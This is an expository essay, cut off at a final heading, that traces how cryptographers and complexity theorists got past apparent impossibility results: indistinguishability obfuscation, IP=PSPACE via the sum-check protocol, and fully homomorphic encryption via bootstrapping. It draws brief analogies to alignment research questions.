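This argument works for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, accepts inputs of only one length, and an obfuscated circuit may be too long to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues therefore used pseudorandom functions to build a replacement for the second mode that can test a circuit too large to feed in whole.

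They then tested how far the definition would have to change before the theorem stopped applying, and found that small changes were not enough. The theorem still applies if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, if it only has to hide one bit, or if the obfuscated program may occasionally give a wrong answer. Under common hardness assumptions, it also applies to circuits of very low complexity. Some encryption and signature schemes even meet the usual definitions of security, yet anyone can extract the secret key from any program that encrypts or signs with it.

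### A weaker goal that looked useless

The same paper proposed *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell which one an obfuscated circuit came from. For instance, one program might compute x(a + b) and another ax + bx. An iO scheme may reveal the function but must hide which formula the programmer used.

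The self-testing program does not refute this, because every program that computes the same function reveals the same fact, and iO does not require hiding what all equivalent programs reveal. Without a time limit, iO is easy to achieve. The obfuscator goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the right function, so equivalent circuits produce identical results. The search takes exponential time, and Barak and colleagues thought it gave only "very slight" hope that an efficient version existed.

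They also thought that iO would have limited uses, because it guarantees nothing about two programs that compute different functions. Oded Goldreich, one of the seven, later admitted in his comments on *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* that he had regarded iO mainly as something the theorem hadn't excluded. The only application anyone had described was a destructive one, removing identifying marks that vendors hide in their programs. If a mark doesn't change what a program computes, iO removes it, since otherwise people could distinguish the obfuscated marked program from the obfuscated original.

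According to Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*, the theorem led to widespread pessimism, and research on obfuscation largely stalled for a decade. But in 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an efficient iO scheme would hide as much as any obfuscator could, which suggested that iO was worth pursuing. Suppose some other obfuscator can hide a password in a banking program. Its output computes the same function as the original program, so if both are padded to the same size and run through iO, nobody can tell the results apart. Anyone who could read the password in only one result could tell them apart, so iO must hide the password too.

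This still left open which secrets any obfuscator could hide, and nobody knew how to build iO. In Quanta Magazine's *Perfecting the Art of Sensible Nonsense* (2014), Amit Sahai, another of the seven, described the period as one of dead ends and small results. He said that everyone was very pessimistic, but that he found the problem too beautiful to leave.

### A construction and its uses

The first candidate came out of work on a different problem. Sahai and five others were trying to build functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one chosen function of some encrypted data and nothing else. After many failed attempts they had a complicated scheme that they couldn't break, and while simplifying it they noticed that it could obfuscate programs. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*, described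 how it works:

1. Convert a shallow circuit into a list of pairs of matrices. To run the circuit on an input, choose one matrix from each pair according to a bit of the input, and multiply the chosen matrices in order. The product is the identity matrix exactly when the circuit's output is 0.
2. Multiply the matrices by random ones that cancel out in the full product, so that each matrix looks random on its own.
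3. Hide the entries with a *multilinear map*, which lets anyone add and multiply hidden numbers in certain permitted ways and test whether the final result is zero. Ideally, it reveals nothing else.
4. For larger programs, encrypt the program with a scheme that allows computation on encrypted data, and obfuscate only the small circuit that decrypts the answer.

Garg and his co-authors proved that an attacker who uses only the permitted operations must fail. But an attacker could also look directly at how the map represents its hidden numbers, and security against that depended on a new hardness assumption made for the purpose.

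The paper also explained how to use iO to hide a secret, by writing a program that has an equivalent version without the secret. Suppose someone wants to encrypt a bit so that anybody who solves a given puzzle can read it. They obfuscate a program that returns the bit when given a correct solution and an error message otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the programs containing 0 and 1 both return the error every time, so they compute the same function and iO hides which bit is inside.

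Two days later, Sahai and Brent Waters posted a second paper that used a similar idea to carry out Diffie and Hellman's suggestion. Let F be a pseudorandom function with a secret key K. The published program takes a message m and a random string r, and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch r into a string t twice as long. It outputs t together with m masked by F(K, t). The owner of K can recompute the mask and remove it.

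To prove that the obfuscated program hides the message, Sahai and Waters imagine replacing the t in one encrypted message with a truly random string of the same length, t*. Nobody can notice, because the generator's outputs look random. But if r has n bits, the generator produces at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so the program can almost certainly never produce t*. Replacing K with a "punctured" key that works everywhere except at t* therefore doesn't change the function the program computes. By the definition of iO, nobody can notice this change either. The punctured key reveals nothing about F(K, t*), so the mask looks random and the message is hidden.

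Sahai and Waters obtained digital signatures and many other standard tools from iO, as well as deniable encryption, which lets a sender convincingly pretend to have sent a different message. Nobody had known how to build that before. In the next six months, Quanta Magazine reported, more papers with "obfuscation" in the title appeared on the field's main preprint archive than in the previous 17 years. (Alignment researchers have since used iO as an objection to the hope of explaining every neural network.)

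### Breaks, patches and doubts

In 2014 Waters, Allison Bishop and Craig Gentry showed that breaking their iO scheme would require breaking one of their simple assumptions about multilinear maps. The maps had entered cryptography only in 2013, and Waters told Quanta Magazine (*A New Design for Cryptography's Black Box*, 2015) that nobody would be shocked if they failed.

Researchers were already exploiting a weakness in the test for zero, which leaked information about the calculation leading up to it. In 2015 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues used such leaks to recover the secrets of a multilinear map built from integers. Its designers published a repaired version the same year, and two teams broke that within months. Many of these attacks needed published encodings of zero, which an obfuscator can withhold. In 2016 Eric Miles, Sahai and Mark Zhandry found an attack that did not need them, and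 it broke several obfuscators built on the original lattice-based map. Researchers designed new obfuscators to resist the known attacks, and others found new attacks on some of those.

Huijia Lin wondered whether iO needed such powerful maps. A multilinear map evaluates polynomials on hidden numbers, and a polynomial's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. In 2016 she showed how to build iO from maps that handle only polynomials of degree 30 or less. Over the next couple of years, she, Sahai and others reduced this to degree 3. In theory this was a big improvement, but the known degree-3 maps were as insecure as the general ones, and cryptographers knew how to build secure maps only up to degree 2.

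The pseudorandom generators that might have closed the gap kept failing too. Two papers in 2017 broke one family. People trying to build iO did much of the work of breaking proposed versions of it, including Sahai and his student Aayush Jain, who co-wrote a 2019 attack on other generators.

Several of them later recalled this period in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography* (2020). Boaz Barak, who was first author on the impossibility paper, remembered people starting to feel that "maybe this whole enterprise is doomed". Goldwasser said that the zealots kept working, but that there were fewer and fewer of them. When Jain gave a talk in Japan in 2018, an audience member said he had thought iO didn't exist. But they were all looking back after the problem was solved, and nobody asked the people who had left. The forecasts from 2015 are better evidence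 of what researchers believed at the time. Bishop said she wouldn't bet against simple, solid assumptions for iO within a decade, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan thought it might take a couple of years, though it took five.

### Four well-studied assumptions

Lin, Jain, Sahai and two colleagues found a compromise between degree 2 and degree 3 by letting users see some of the variables and limiting the polynomials to degree 2 in the hidden ones. They could build such maps securely, but to reach iO they also needed a generator with a *structured seed*, which is part public and part private. The generator's output must look random even to someone who sees the public part, and it must be computable with at most degree 2 in the private part.

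Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built this generator, and so proved that iO exists if four problems are hard. In each problem, an attacker tries to distinguish structured data from random data:

- **SXDH** (symmetric external Diffie–Hellman) involves two groups whose elements can be combined by a bilinear map. Given gˣ and gʸ in either group, the attacker must tell gˣʸ from a random element. Cryptographers first defined this assumption in 2005.
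- **Learning with errors (LWE)** gives the attacker many linear equations in a secret vector, modulo a prime, with a small error in each. The attacker must tell the results from random numbers. It also dates from 2005.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN)**, in the version used here, is similar, but most of the equations are exact and a few are off by a random amount. It belongs to a family of decoding problems that researchers have studied since the 1950s.
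- **A local pseudorandom generator** stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits, for some τ above 0, and each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits. The attacker must tell the output from random bits. Goldreich proposed such generators for cryptography in 2000.

The proof requires these problems to resist attackers with subexponential running time, which is more than polynomial but much less than 2ⁿ.

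The main new idea was to build the structured-seed generator from LPN. The construction starts with a local generator G and a random input σ. It publishes a random matrix A and the vector b = sA + e + σ, where s is a short secret vector and the error e is zero in most places. By the LPN assumption, b looks random and therefore hides σ. Someone who knows s can compute b − sA, which equals σ wherever e is zero. Each output bit of G depends on only a few input bits, so running G on this slightly wrong input still gets most output bits right. The private seed contains compressed corrections for the rest. It also contains precomputed products of the entries of s, so that the final calculation never multiplies more than two private values together. There are few enough of these products to store because s is much shorter than σ.

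Every earlier iO construction had needed an assumption invented for iO. Researchers had introduced these four for other purposes and already used them in many other schemes, so breaking one would damage much more than iO. Cryptographers had also been looking for weaknesses in them long before 2020, though the assumptions could still be false. Earlier, less secure constructions that relied on new assumptions had supplied useful tools for the final proof, according to the Allen School (2020), Lin's department at the University of Washington.

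### Still far from practical use

Nobody can run a secure iO scheme on a useful program. Vaikuntanathan guessed in 2015 that obfuscating and running one would take hundreds of years. Writing about the 2020 result in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) spoke of several days for simple calculations. The most recent estimate, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), is much worse. *Obfuscation* puts the running time of the schemes with the best security proofs above λ¹⁰, where λ measures how hard the scheme is to break and is usually 100 or 120. That is more than 10²⁰ when λ = 100, and Buterin says that in practice a run would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

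Faster schemes rely on less-tested assumptions. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) describes diamond iO, which adds new lattice assumptions and is vastly faster but still infeasible. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes local mixing, which adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for equivalent ones. Its security doesn't reduce to any well-known problem. Its designers hope that repeated attack and repair will produce something secure, as happened with hash functions, and that AI can do decades of that work in a few years. Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet", since similar attempts to hide keys inside software have a long record of failure.

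Some groups have begun to write code. One is Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team trying to make iO practical. Its 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists the work as 10% complete. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, which introduces a podcast interview with the team, still describes truly practical iO as a long way off.

A large quantum computer would break SXDH and with it the 2020 construction. Several other candidates might withstand quantum attacks, but they again use newer assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) summarises a 2025 candidate that combines NTRU, an established lattice assumption, with a new variant of LWE.

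In November 2026 Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattice problems, including a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes schemes more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that the results included no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) reached the same view. The 2020 construction uses an unstructured version of LWE, so these results do not break it.

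Theorists are meanwhile trying to get more from weaker forms of iO. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obfuscate programs that take inputs of unlimited length, with a guarantee that covers pairs of programs whose equivalence has a certain kind of proof. The construction needs iO to resist only polynomial attackers, whereas earlier ones needed it to resist subexponential attackers.

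### What researchers could see at each stage

In 2001 iO had little in its favour except an exact definition. With that definition, anyone could check in 2001 that the self-testing program didn't refute iO, and in 2020 that the new construction achieved it. A group that weakens an informal goal such as ELK can't easily check whether the old counterexample also defeats the new goal, and may take years to discover that it does.

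Uses for iO came much later. If cryptographers had pursued only weaker goals with known applications, they would have abandoned iO in its first decade, and several of the people who proposed it would have had no argument against dropping it. The 2007 result gave them a fairly abstract reason to continue. After 2013 the case for continuing was much stronger, since iO would give them functional and deniable encryption even if nobody ever recovered the original goal. The candidate paper later received the IEEE Computer Society's Test of Time 2013 Award, although attackers had broken the multilinear maps it relied on.

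The assumptions also became more standard, but this was hard to interpret at the time. Reducing the degree from 30 to 3 did not make any scheme secure, and in 2018 nobody could be sure that the last step was possible. The reductions were still better evidence of progress than the patches to multilinear maps, because a patch restored a scheme only until the next attack, while each reduction proved that a simpler ingredient would be enough, and that proof remained valid after the ingredient failed. By 2020 the researchers needed only one more object, and they could state exactly what it had to do.

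## Using a technique the objection does not cover: interactive proofs

The theorem about obfuscation ruled out a goal. In the 1980s, complexity theorists had a result about interactive proofs between a weak verifier and a powerful prover that applied only to the methods they were using, though it looked similarly discouraging. At the end of 1989, a new method got around it in about a month.

### Oracles that give opposite answers

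P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. For example, one problem in NP asks whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, and a colouring that works is a proof that the answer is "yes". Whether P and NP are the same class is the most famous question in the field.

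Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) showed in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* that P and NP are equal if every machine can query a certain oracle, and different if every machine can query another.

The first oracle solves any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With this oracle, an efficient algorithm can solve every problem in PSPACE. NP with the same oracle can solve no more than that, because a computer with polynomial memory could try every possible short proof in turn and compute the oracle's answers itself.

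The second oracle holds a set of strings and answers whether a given string is in it. The problem is to decide whether the set contains any string of length n. If it does, that string is a short proof. An algorithm that isn't given the string has 2ⁿ candidates to search and time to ask about only a small fraction of them. Baker and colleagues built the set by going through all the efficient algorithms one at a time, choosing a larger n for each. If the algorithm answered yes, they put no string of that length in the set. If it answered no, they added a string it hadn't asked about. Every efficient algorithm therefore gets at least one case wrong.

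A proof *relativises* if it stays valid when every machine in it gets the same oracle. A relativising proof that P equals NP would also apply with the second oracle, where the two differ. A relativising proof that they differ would likewise contradict the first. So no relativising proof can settle the question. This barrier mattered because nearly all the techniques of the time relativised, including having one machine simulate another and diagonalisation, which defeats every algorithm on a list in turn, as in the second construction.

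Baker and his co-authors treated the result as evidence that the question was hard, and thought that studying specific, natural problems was more promising than general constructions. They also noted that the result depended on how machines consult the oracle. If the oracle's contents are on a tape that machines have to read through, the proofs no longer work.

### One missing string

The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. One example is deciding whether a network *can't* be coloured with three colours. A valid colouring proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knew how to give a short proof for every network where the answer is "yes".

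Interaction was known to help with some claims of this kind. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) describes how a prover can show that two networks are different, and not one network with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. It does this n times. The prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same it has to guess, and its chance of being right every time is 1 in 2ⁿ.

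In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser published an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, gives a slightly stronger construction that shows why. The oracle again holds a set of strings, and the prover claims that the set contains *every* string of length n. Suppose that n is 100, that the verifier makes at most a million queries, and that the prover convinces it when no string is missing. There are about 10³⁰ strings of that length, so for at least one of them the chance that the verifier queries it is no more than about 1 in 10²⁴. If that string is removed, the claim becomes false, but a prover that gives the same answers as before will convince the verifier almost as often.

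*Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, concludes from the 1988 result that either interactive proofs are not much more powerful than ordinary ones, or showing that they are takes techniques that don't relativise. Most people at the time took the first possibility more seriously. Fortnow later recalled in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Sipser had conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proof even without an oracle. People were also generally pessimistic about solving problems whose answer depends on the oracle. *Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, quotes the computer scientist John Hopcroft, who wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet solved such a problem and that people generally took them to be "beyond the current state of mathematics".

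### From Nisan's e-mail to Shamir's

In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai calls the oracle results an "emotional barrier". He thought it took considerable courage even to look for an interactive proof for a function as hard as the permanent. The permanent of an n × n matrix is found by taking every way of choosing n entries, one from each row and column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. Theorists had learned that summer that computing it is at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that includes both NP and coNP.

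On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan told a few colleagues by e-mail that the permanent has an interactive proof with several provers who cannot communicate with one another. Part of the idea came from work on testing software, where Richard Lipton had noticed that a program that computes the permanent correctly for most matrices can be used to compute it for any matrix. To find the permanent of A, one chooses a random matrix B and runs the program on A + B, A + 2B and so on up to A + (n + 1)B. Each of these matrices looks random, so its answer for each is probably correct. The permanent of A + zB is a polynomial in z of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it, and setting z to 0 gives the permanent of A.

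Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had already shown that the oracle argument works against several provers as well as one. Nisan's method therefore could not relativise, and Babai says that people who knew this saw that one prover might be enough. Fortnow kept asking questions, and by 11 December he, Nisan, Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff had a single-prover protocol, which they e-mailed to about three dozen people two days later. The protocol covers the whole polynomial hierarchy, so Fortnow had helped to refute his own conjecture. In the journal version, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) describe it as the first result they knew of to go against a published oracle.

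Many others then tried to extend the protocol to PSPACE. Babai thought there might have been more than a dozen of them, and that they all knew the first announcement would end the race. On 26 December, Adi Shamir sent an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE", where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Theorists already knew that IP was no larger than PSPACE, so his result settled exactly how powerful interactive proofs are.

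### Checking a sum without adding it up

A simplified version of the method, now called the sum-check protocol, avoids the permanent and counts the inputs that make a logical formula true. It first turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes ab. "x or y" means that x and y are not both false, so it becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which simplifies to

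g(x, y) = x + y − xy.

The four inputs give 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the sum is 3. Adding up four values is easy, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so the verifier needs another way to check the prover's claim.

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers that differ by a multiple of 97 count as equal. The prover first sends a polynomial in x, which should be g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). Since g(x, 0) is x and g(x, 1) is 1, an honest prover sends 1 + x. The verifier accepts only straight lines as messages, because x and y each appear in g only to the first power. It checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. It then picks a random x from 0 to 96, and the prover must send g for that x as a polynomial in y. After a similar check, the verifier picks a random y and computes g at the chosen point for itself.

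The table shows one run with an honest prover and one with a prover that claims the sum is 4.

| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 4 |
| First message | 1 + x | 1 + 2x |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Verifier picks x = 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Second message | 10 − 9y | 10 + y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 11 = 21 |
| Verifier picks y = 5 | −35, which equals 62 | 15 |
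| Verifier computes g(10, 5) | 62, so it accepts | 62, so it rejects |

The liar passes every check until the last one. It can't send the true first message, because the values of 1 + x add up to 3, not 4. It has to send a different line, and two different lines agree on at most one of the 97 possible values of x, which here is x = 0. If the verifier picks that value, the liar can answer truthfully from then on and pass. Otherwise it has to defend another false claim, here that the next two values add up to 21, with a second false line. That gives it one more chance of at most 1 in 97, so the liar passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

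A larger prime makes the liar's chance of success negligible. For a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 symbols, the verifier can use a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, which also keeps the true count below the prime. In each of 100 rounds, the liar's polynomial and the true one agree on at most 1,000 values, so the liar's total chance is at most 100,000 divided by the prime, or less than 1 in 10²⁴. To prove a coNP claim, such as that no input makes the formula true, the prover claims that the sum is 0.

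Shamir's extension covers formulas with "for every x" and "there is a y". The natural translation of "for every x" multiplies the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which can double the degree in all the other variables. After 100 such steps the degree could be 2¹⁰⁰, too high for the prover to write the polynomial down. Shamir introduced new copies of the variables after each "for every", so that no variable goes through more than two of these multiplications. The degree then grows only in proportion to the length of the original formula.

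### The step that opens the black box

The verifier's final check is to compute g(10, 5). Ten and five are not truth values, so this is not one of the four inputs in the original question. The verifier can compute g(10, 5) because it has the formula for g.

Suppose an oracle held the four values of g instead. It could answer queries about 0s and 1s but not about (10, 5). The verifier would have to work out the missing value from

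g(10, 5) = 36·g(0, 0) − 45·g(0, 1) − 40·g(1, 0) + 50·g(1, 1),

which takes all four answers. With 100 variables, it would need about 10³⁰ answers. (Human judgement may close this escape for AI debate, because nobody has a formula for it.)

The same equation shows why the missing string is no longer a problem. Changing any one of the four values changes g(10, 5), since none of the coefficients is a multiple of 97. With more variables, changing one value still changes the polynomial at almost every point when the prime is large. A verifier that can compute the polynomial at a random point would therefore almost certainly get a different result, even though it would almost certainly miss the change if it sampled the original inputs.

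Researchers disagreed about which feature of the proof prevents it from relativising. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani attributed it to local checkability, which means that one can verify a computation by checking small pieces of it. Fortnow objected that local checkability does relativise if machines have a reasonable way to query the oracle. He thought the cause was algebraic, and showed that IP still equals PSPACE for oracles that also supply the values of the corresponding polynomial at points such as (10, 5). This is good evidence for his explanation, because the theorem holds again once the verifier has these values, which an ordinary oracle does not supply.

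### Random oracles and a new barrier

Someone could still defend oracle evidence by saying that Fortnow and Sipser built their oracle specially to cause trouble. In 1981 John Gill, who had co-written the 1975 paper, and Charles Bennett had proposed avoiding this problem with random oracles, in which a coin flip decides whether each string goes into the set. According to their random oracle hypothesis, a relationship between classes that holds for almost all such oracles also holds with no oracle.

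Chang and colleagues proved that for almost all oracles, some coNP problem has no interactive proof, so a typical oracle gives the wrong answer too. People had found earlier counterexamples to the random oracle hypothesis easier to dismiss as artificial.

The paper also shows how much oracle results depend on definitions. In an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier must accept true claims with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3. Chang and colleagues defined a looser class, IPP, in which the probability only has to be above 1/2 for true claims and below 1/2 for false ones. IPP equals PSPACE for every oracle. With no oracle, IP and IPP are the same class, but a random oracle almost always separates them.

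Fortnow argued that nobody should ever have believed the hypothesis. A random set contains a lot of information, and some kinds of machine can extract more of it than others. Without an oracle, machines don't have this information, so he saw no reason to expect the results to carry over.

The new technique also has limits. In *Algebrization* (2008), Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proposed a stricter test than relativisation. To check a claim that one class contains another, they give the simulating machine both the oracle and its polynomial extension. They showed that the known results based on turning formulas into polynomials pass this test, or *algebrise*, but that almost all the major open problems, including P versus NP, need techniques that don't. As *An axiomatic approach to algebrization* points out, Fortnow had earlier shown that many of the new results hold for his algebraic oracles,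 but not that such oracles disagree about P versus NP.

The boundaries of this second barrier are less clear. *Affine Relativization* says there is no general way to check whether a proof idea will algebrise. It cites Impagliazzo's observation that one half of the theorem about several provers does not algebrise, although its proof seems to use the same techniques as the single-prover result. *Algebrization*, however, lists that theorem among those that algebrise. So the definition may not fully capture the method it was meant to describe.

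### The evidence available in 1988

A reader of the 1975 paper could have found an oracle with the opposite result. Relative to an oracle for PSPACE, P equals NP, so coNP equals P too. The verifier can then solve every coNP problem without a prover, so each one trivially has an interactive proof. Since the answer depends on the oracle, the 1988 oracle was no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

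The construction also depended on hiding information. The verifier failed because it could read only a tiny part of the set, whereas a verifier given a real formula or network can read all of it. Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman had made a similar point about P and NP in 1984. An NP machine can make exponentially many oracle queries across all its possible runs, while a P machine can make only polynomially many. If both were limited to polynomially many, an oracle that separated the two classes would prove that they also differ without an oracle. Hartmanis and colleagues describe this as perhaps the first real blow to the use of oracles as evidence.

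In 1977 Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that a computer with a given amount of memory can solve more problems than one limited to the same number of steps. Hartmanis and colleagues show that this is false relative to a certain oracle, even though the proof consists essentially of simulation and diagonalisation. Hopcroft's own theorem was therefore already a counterexample to his 1984 remark. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because it is unclear how a machine with limited memory should consult an oracle. Fortnow thinks that most of the early examples arose from giving machines the wrong kind of access to the oracle.

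Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos gave the more relevant warning in the 1980s, without using an oracle. They showed that if all coNP problems had interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which most theorists thought unlikely. That result still stands, but it never covered protocols whose number of rounds grows with the input. Lund and colleagues believed their protocol was the first that seemed to need a growing number of rounds.

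An observer in 1988 could have worked out that the oracle result was weak evidence against interactive proofs for coNP, but could not have known that a proof was a year away. P versus NP also has oracles on both sides and the same unequal access to them, but turning formulas into polynomials is not enough to settle it. The oracle result was much better evidence about which methods would fail. Fortnow wrote a few years later that, apart from some work on interactive proofs, all the results in complexity theory since 1975 had relativised. So anyone trying to prove the coNP claim in 1988 had good reason to stop trying standard simulations and look for a method that used the formula itself.

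Trying to build an oracle could also show researchers where to look for a proof. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser tried to build an oracle for which interactive proofs are more powerful when the verifier keeps its coin flips secret. The attempt failed, and the way it failed led them to a proof that secrecy makes no difference.

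## Stopping errors from accumulating: encrypted and quantum computation

Oracle results discouraged people from looking for interactive proofs, but didn't measure how far anyone was from finding one. In encrypted computation and quantum computing, the main objection was a calculation showing that each step adds a small error and that the errors grow until the result is useless. Cryptographers and physicists both got around this problem by refreshing the data during the computation, before the errors had grown too large.

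### Computing on data nobody can read

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on another firm's computer. If the company encrypts the records, the firm's staff can't read them, but the computer can't calculate the average loan either. They proposed encryption schemes that would let the computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. Cryptographers now call a scheme *fully homomorphic* if it allows any computation on encrypted data.

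RSA, which Rivest and Adleman had just invented with Adi Shamir, already allowed multiplication. It encrypts x as xᵉ modulo n, and xᵉyᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, so multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives the encryption of their product. A scheme that also allowed addition could run any program, because additions and multiplications are enough to build every logic gate.

In one of the paper's examples, the company writes numbers in a secret base. In base 17, 23 is (1, 6) and 44 is (2, 10). A computer without access to the base can multiply these like polynomials, without carrying, and get (2, 22, 60). The company decodes this as 2 × 289 + 22 × 17 + 60 = 1,012, which is 23 × 44. But anyone who learns that (1, 6) stands for 23 can work out that the base is 17 and decrypt everything. In the discussion printed with the paper, Michael Rabin raised attacks by people who know some of the data, and Rivest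 agreed that he did not consider any of the schemes "very satisfactory". In *On Privacy Homomorphisms* (1987), Brickell and Yacobi broke all four schemes that allowed addition, two of them using only encrypted messages.

Two negative results seemed to apply to the goal itself. Rivest and his co-authors showed that if the computer can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted numbers is larger, it can find any encrypted value by binary search. A secure scheme can still compare numbers, but it must keep the result encrypted. In 1996 Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton showed that an attacker can break any fully homomorphic scheme in subexponential time if the scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attack does not work on schemes that add randomness to each encryption.

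Few cryptographers seem to have concluded that the goal was impossible. The 1978 paper said that useful schemes probably existed, but left open whether one could be both powerful and highly secure. More than thirty years later, Boneh's student Craig Gentry still described the problem in his doctoral thesis as a "central open problem" (Gentry 2009). The best earlier scheme with compact ciphertexts, published in 2005 by Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim, allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication. It multiplied using a bilinear map, which puts the product into a different group where the map can't be applied again.

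### How the noise grows

In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry explains his solution using a scheme that needs only whole numbers, which he and three colleagues designed after the original one. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit, the user picks a small random number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt, the user finds the distance to the nearest multiple of p and checks whether it is even or odd.

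That distance is called the noise. Without it, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of p, and anyone could find p by computing their greatest common divisor. With noise of the right size, nobody knows an efficient way to find p.

Here is a small example with p = 1,001:

1. Encrypt 1 as 20 × 1,001 + 5 = 20,025, and encrypt another 1 as 31 × 1,001 + 7 = 31,038. The noises are 5 and 7.
2. Add them to get 51,063, which is 12 more than a multiple of 1,001. Since 12 is even, this decrypts to 0, the right answer for 1 + 1 modulo 2.
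3. Multiply them to get 621,535,950, which is 35 more than a multiple of 1,001. Since 35 is odd, this decrypts to 1, which is also right.
4. Multiply the last result by itself. The noise is now 35² = 1,225, which is larger than p. The nearest multiple of p is 224 away, so the answer decrypts to 0 when it should be 1.

Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying them multiplies it. Decryption is reliable only while the noise is less than half of p. With Gentry's suggested sizes and a security level of 100, fresh noise has 100 bits and p has 10,000 bits. Each round of multiplying results together doubles the number of bits in the noise, so the noise has 6,400 bits after six rounds and exceeds p in the seventh. A larger p allows more rounds, but the noise eventually exceeds it too.

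### A scheme that decrypts itself

Decryption removes noise, but the computer doing the work must not have the key. Gentry's idea, called *bootstrapping*, was to give it an encrypted copy of the key and let it decrypt underneath a second layer of encryption:

1. The owner creates two pairs of keys and publishes the first secret key, encrypted under the second public key.
2. The computer works on data encrypted under the first key until the noise is near the limit.
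3. It encrypts each bit of the noisy result again, under the second key.
4. It runs the decryption procedure on the doubly encrypted result and the encrypted secret key, as it would run any other program on encrypted data. This removes the inner layer and leaves the original bit encrypted under the second key alone.

The old noise disappears, because decryption gives the right bit for any noise below the limit. Running the procedure creates new noise, but the amount depends only on how complicated decryption is. If there is room for one more addition or multiplication, the computer can do it, refresh the result under a third key, and continue for as long as the owner has supplied keys. Gentry compares it to workers who assemble jewellery inside locked gloveboxes whose gloves stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the box inside a new one that already contains the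 old box's key, unlocks it there and goes on working.

So a scheme can support a long computation if it can run its own decryption procedure plus one more operation. The whole-number scheme couldn't do this. Decryption involves multiplying the encrypted number by 1/p, and at a security level of 100, some bits of the answer depend on products of roughly 10,000 input bits, while the scheme could handle products of only roughly 100.

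Gentry therefore made decryption simpler. The owner publishes a long list of numbers that contains a small secret subset adding up to almost exactly 1/p. Whoever produces an encrypted number multiplies it in advance by every number on the list. Decryption then only has to add up the few products that belong to the subset, which the scheme can handle. This requires a new assumption that nobody can efficiently find the subset. Gentry could also replace the chain of keys with a single one by assuming that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself, which is usually difficult to prove. His original construction, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, started from a scheme that was "almost bootstrappable" and simplified its decryption in the same way.

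### From half an hour to half a second

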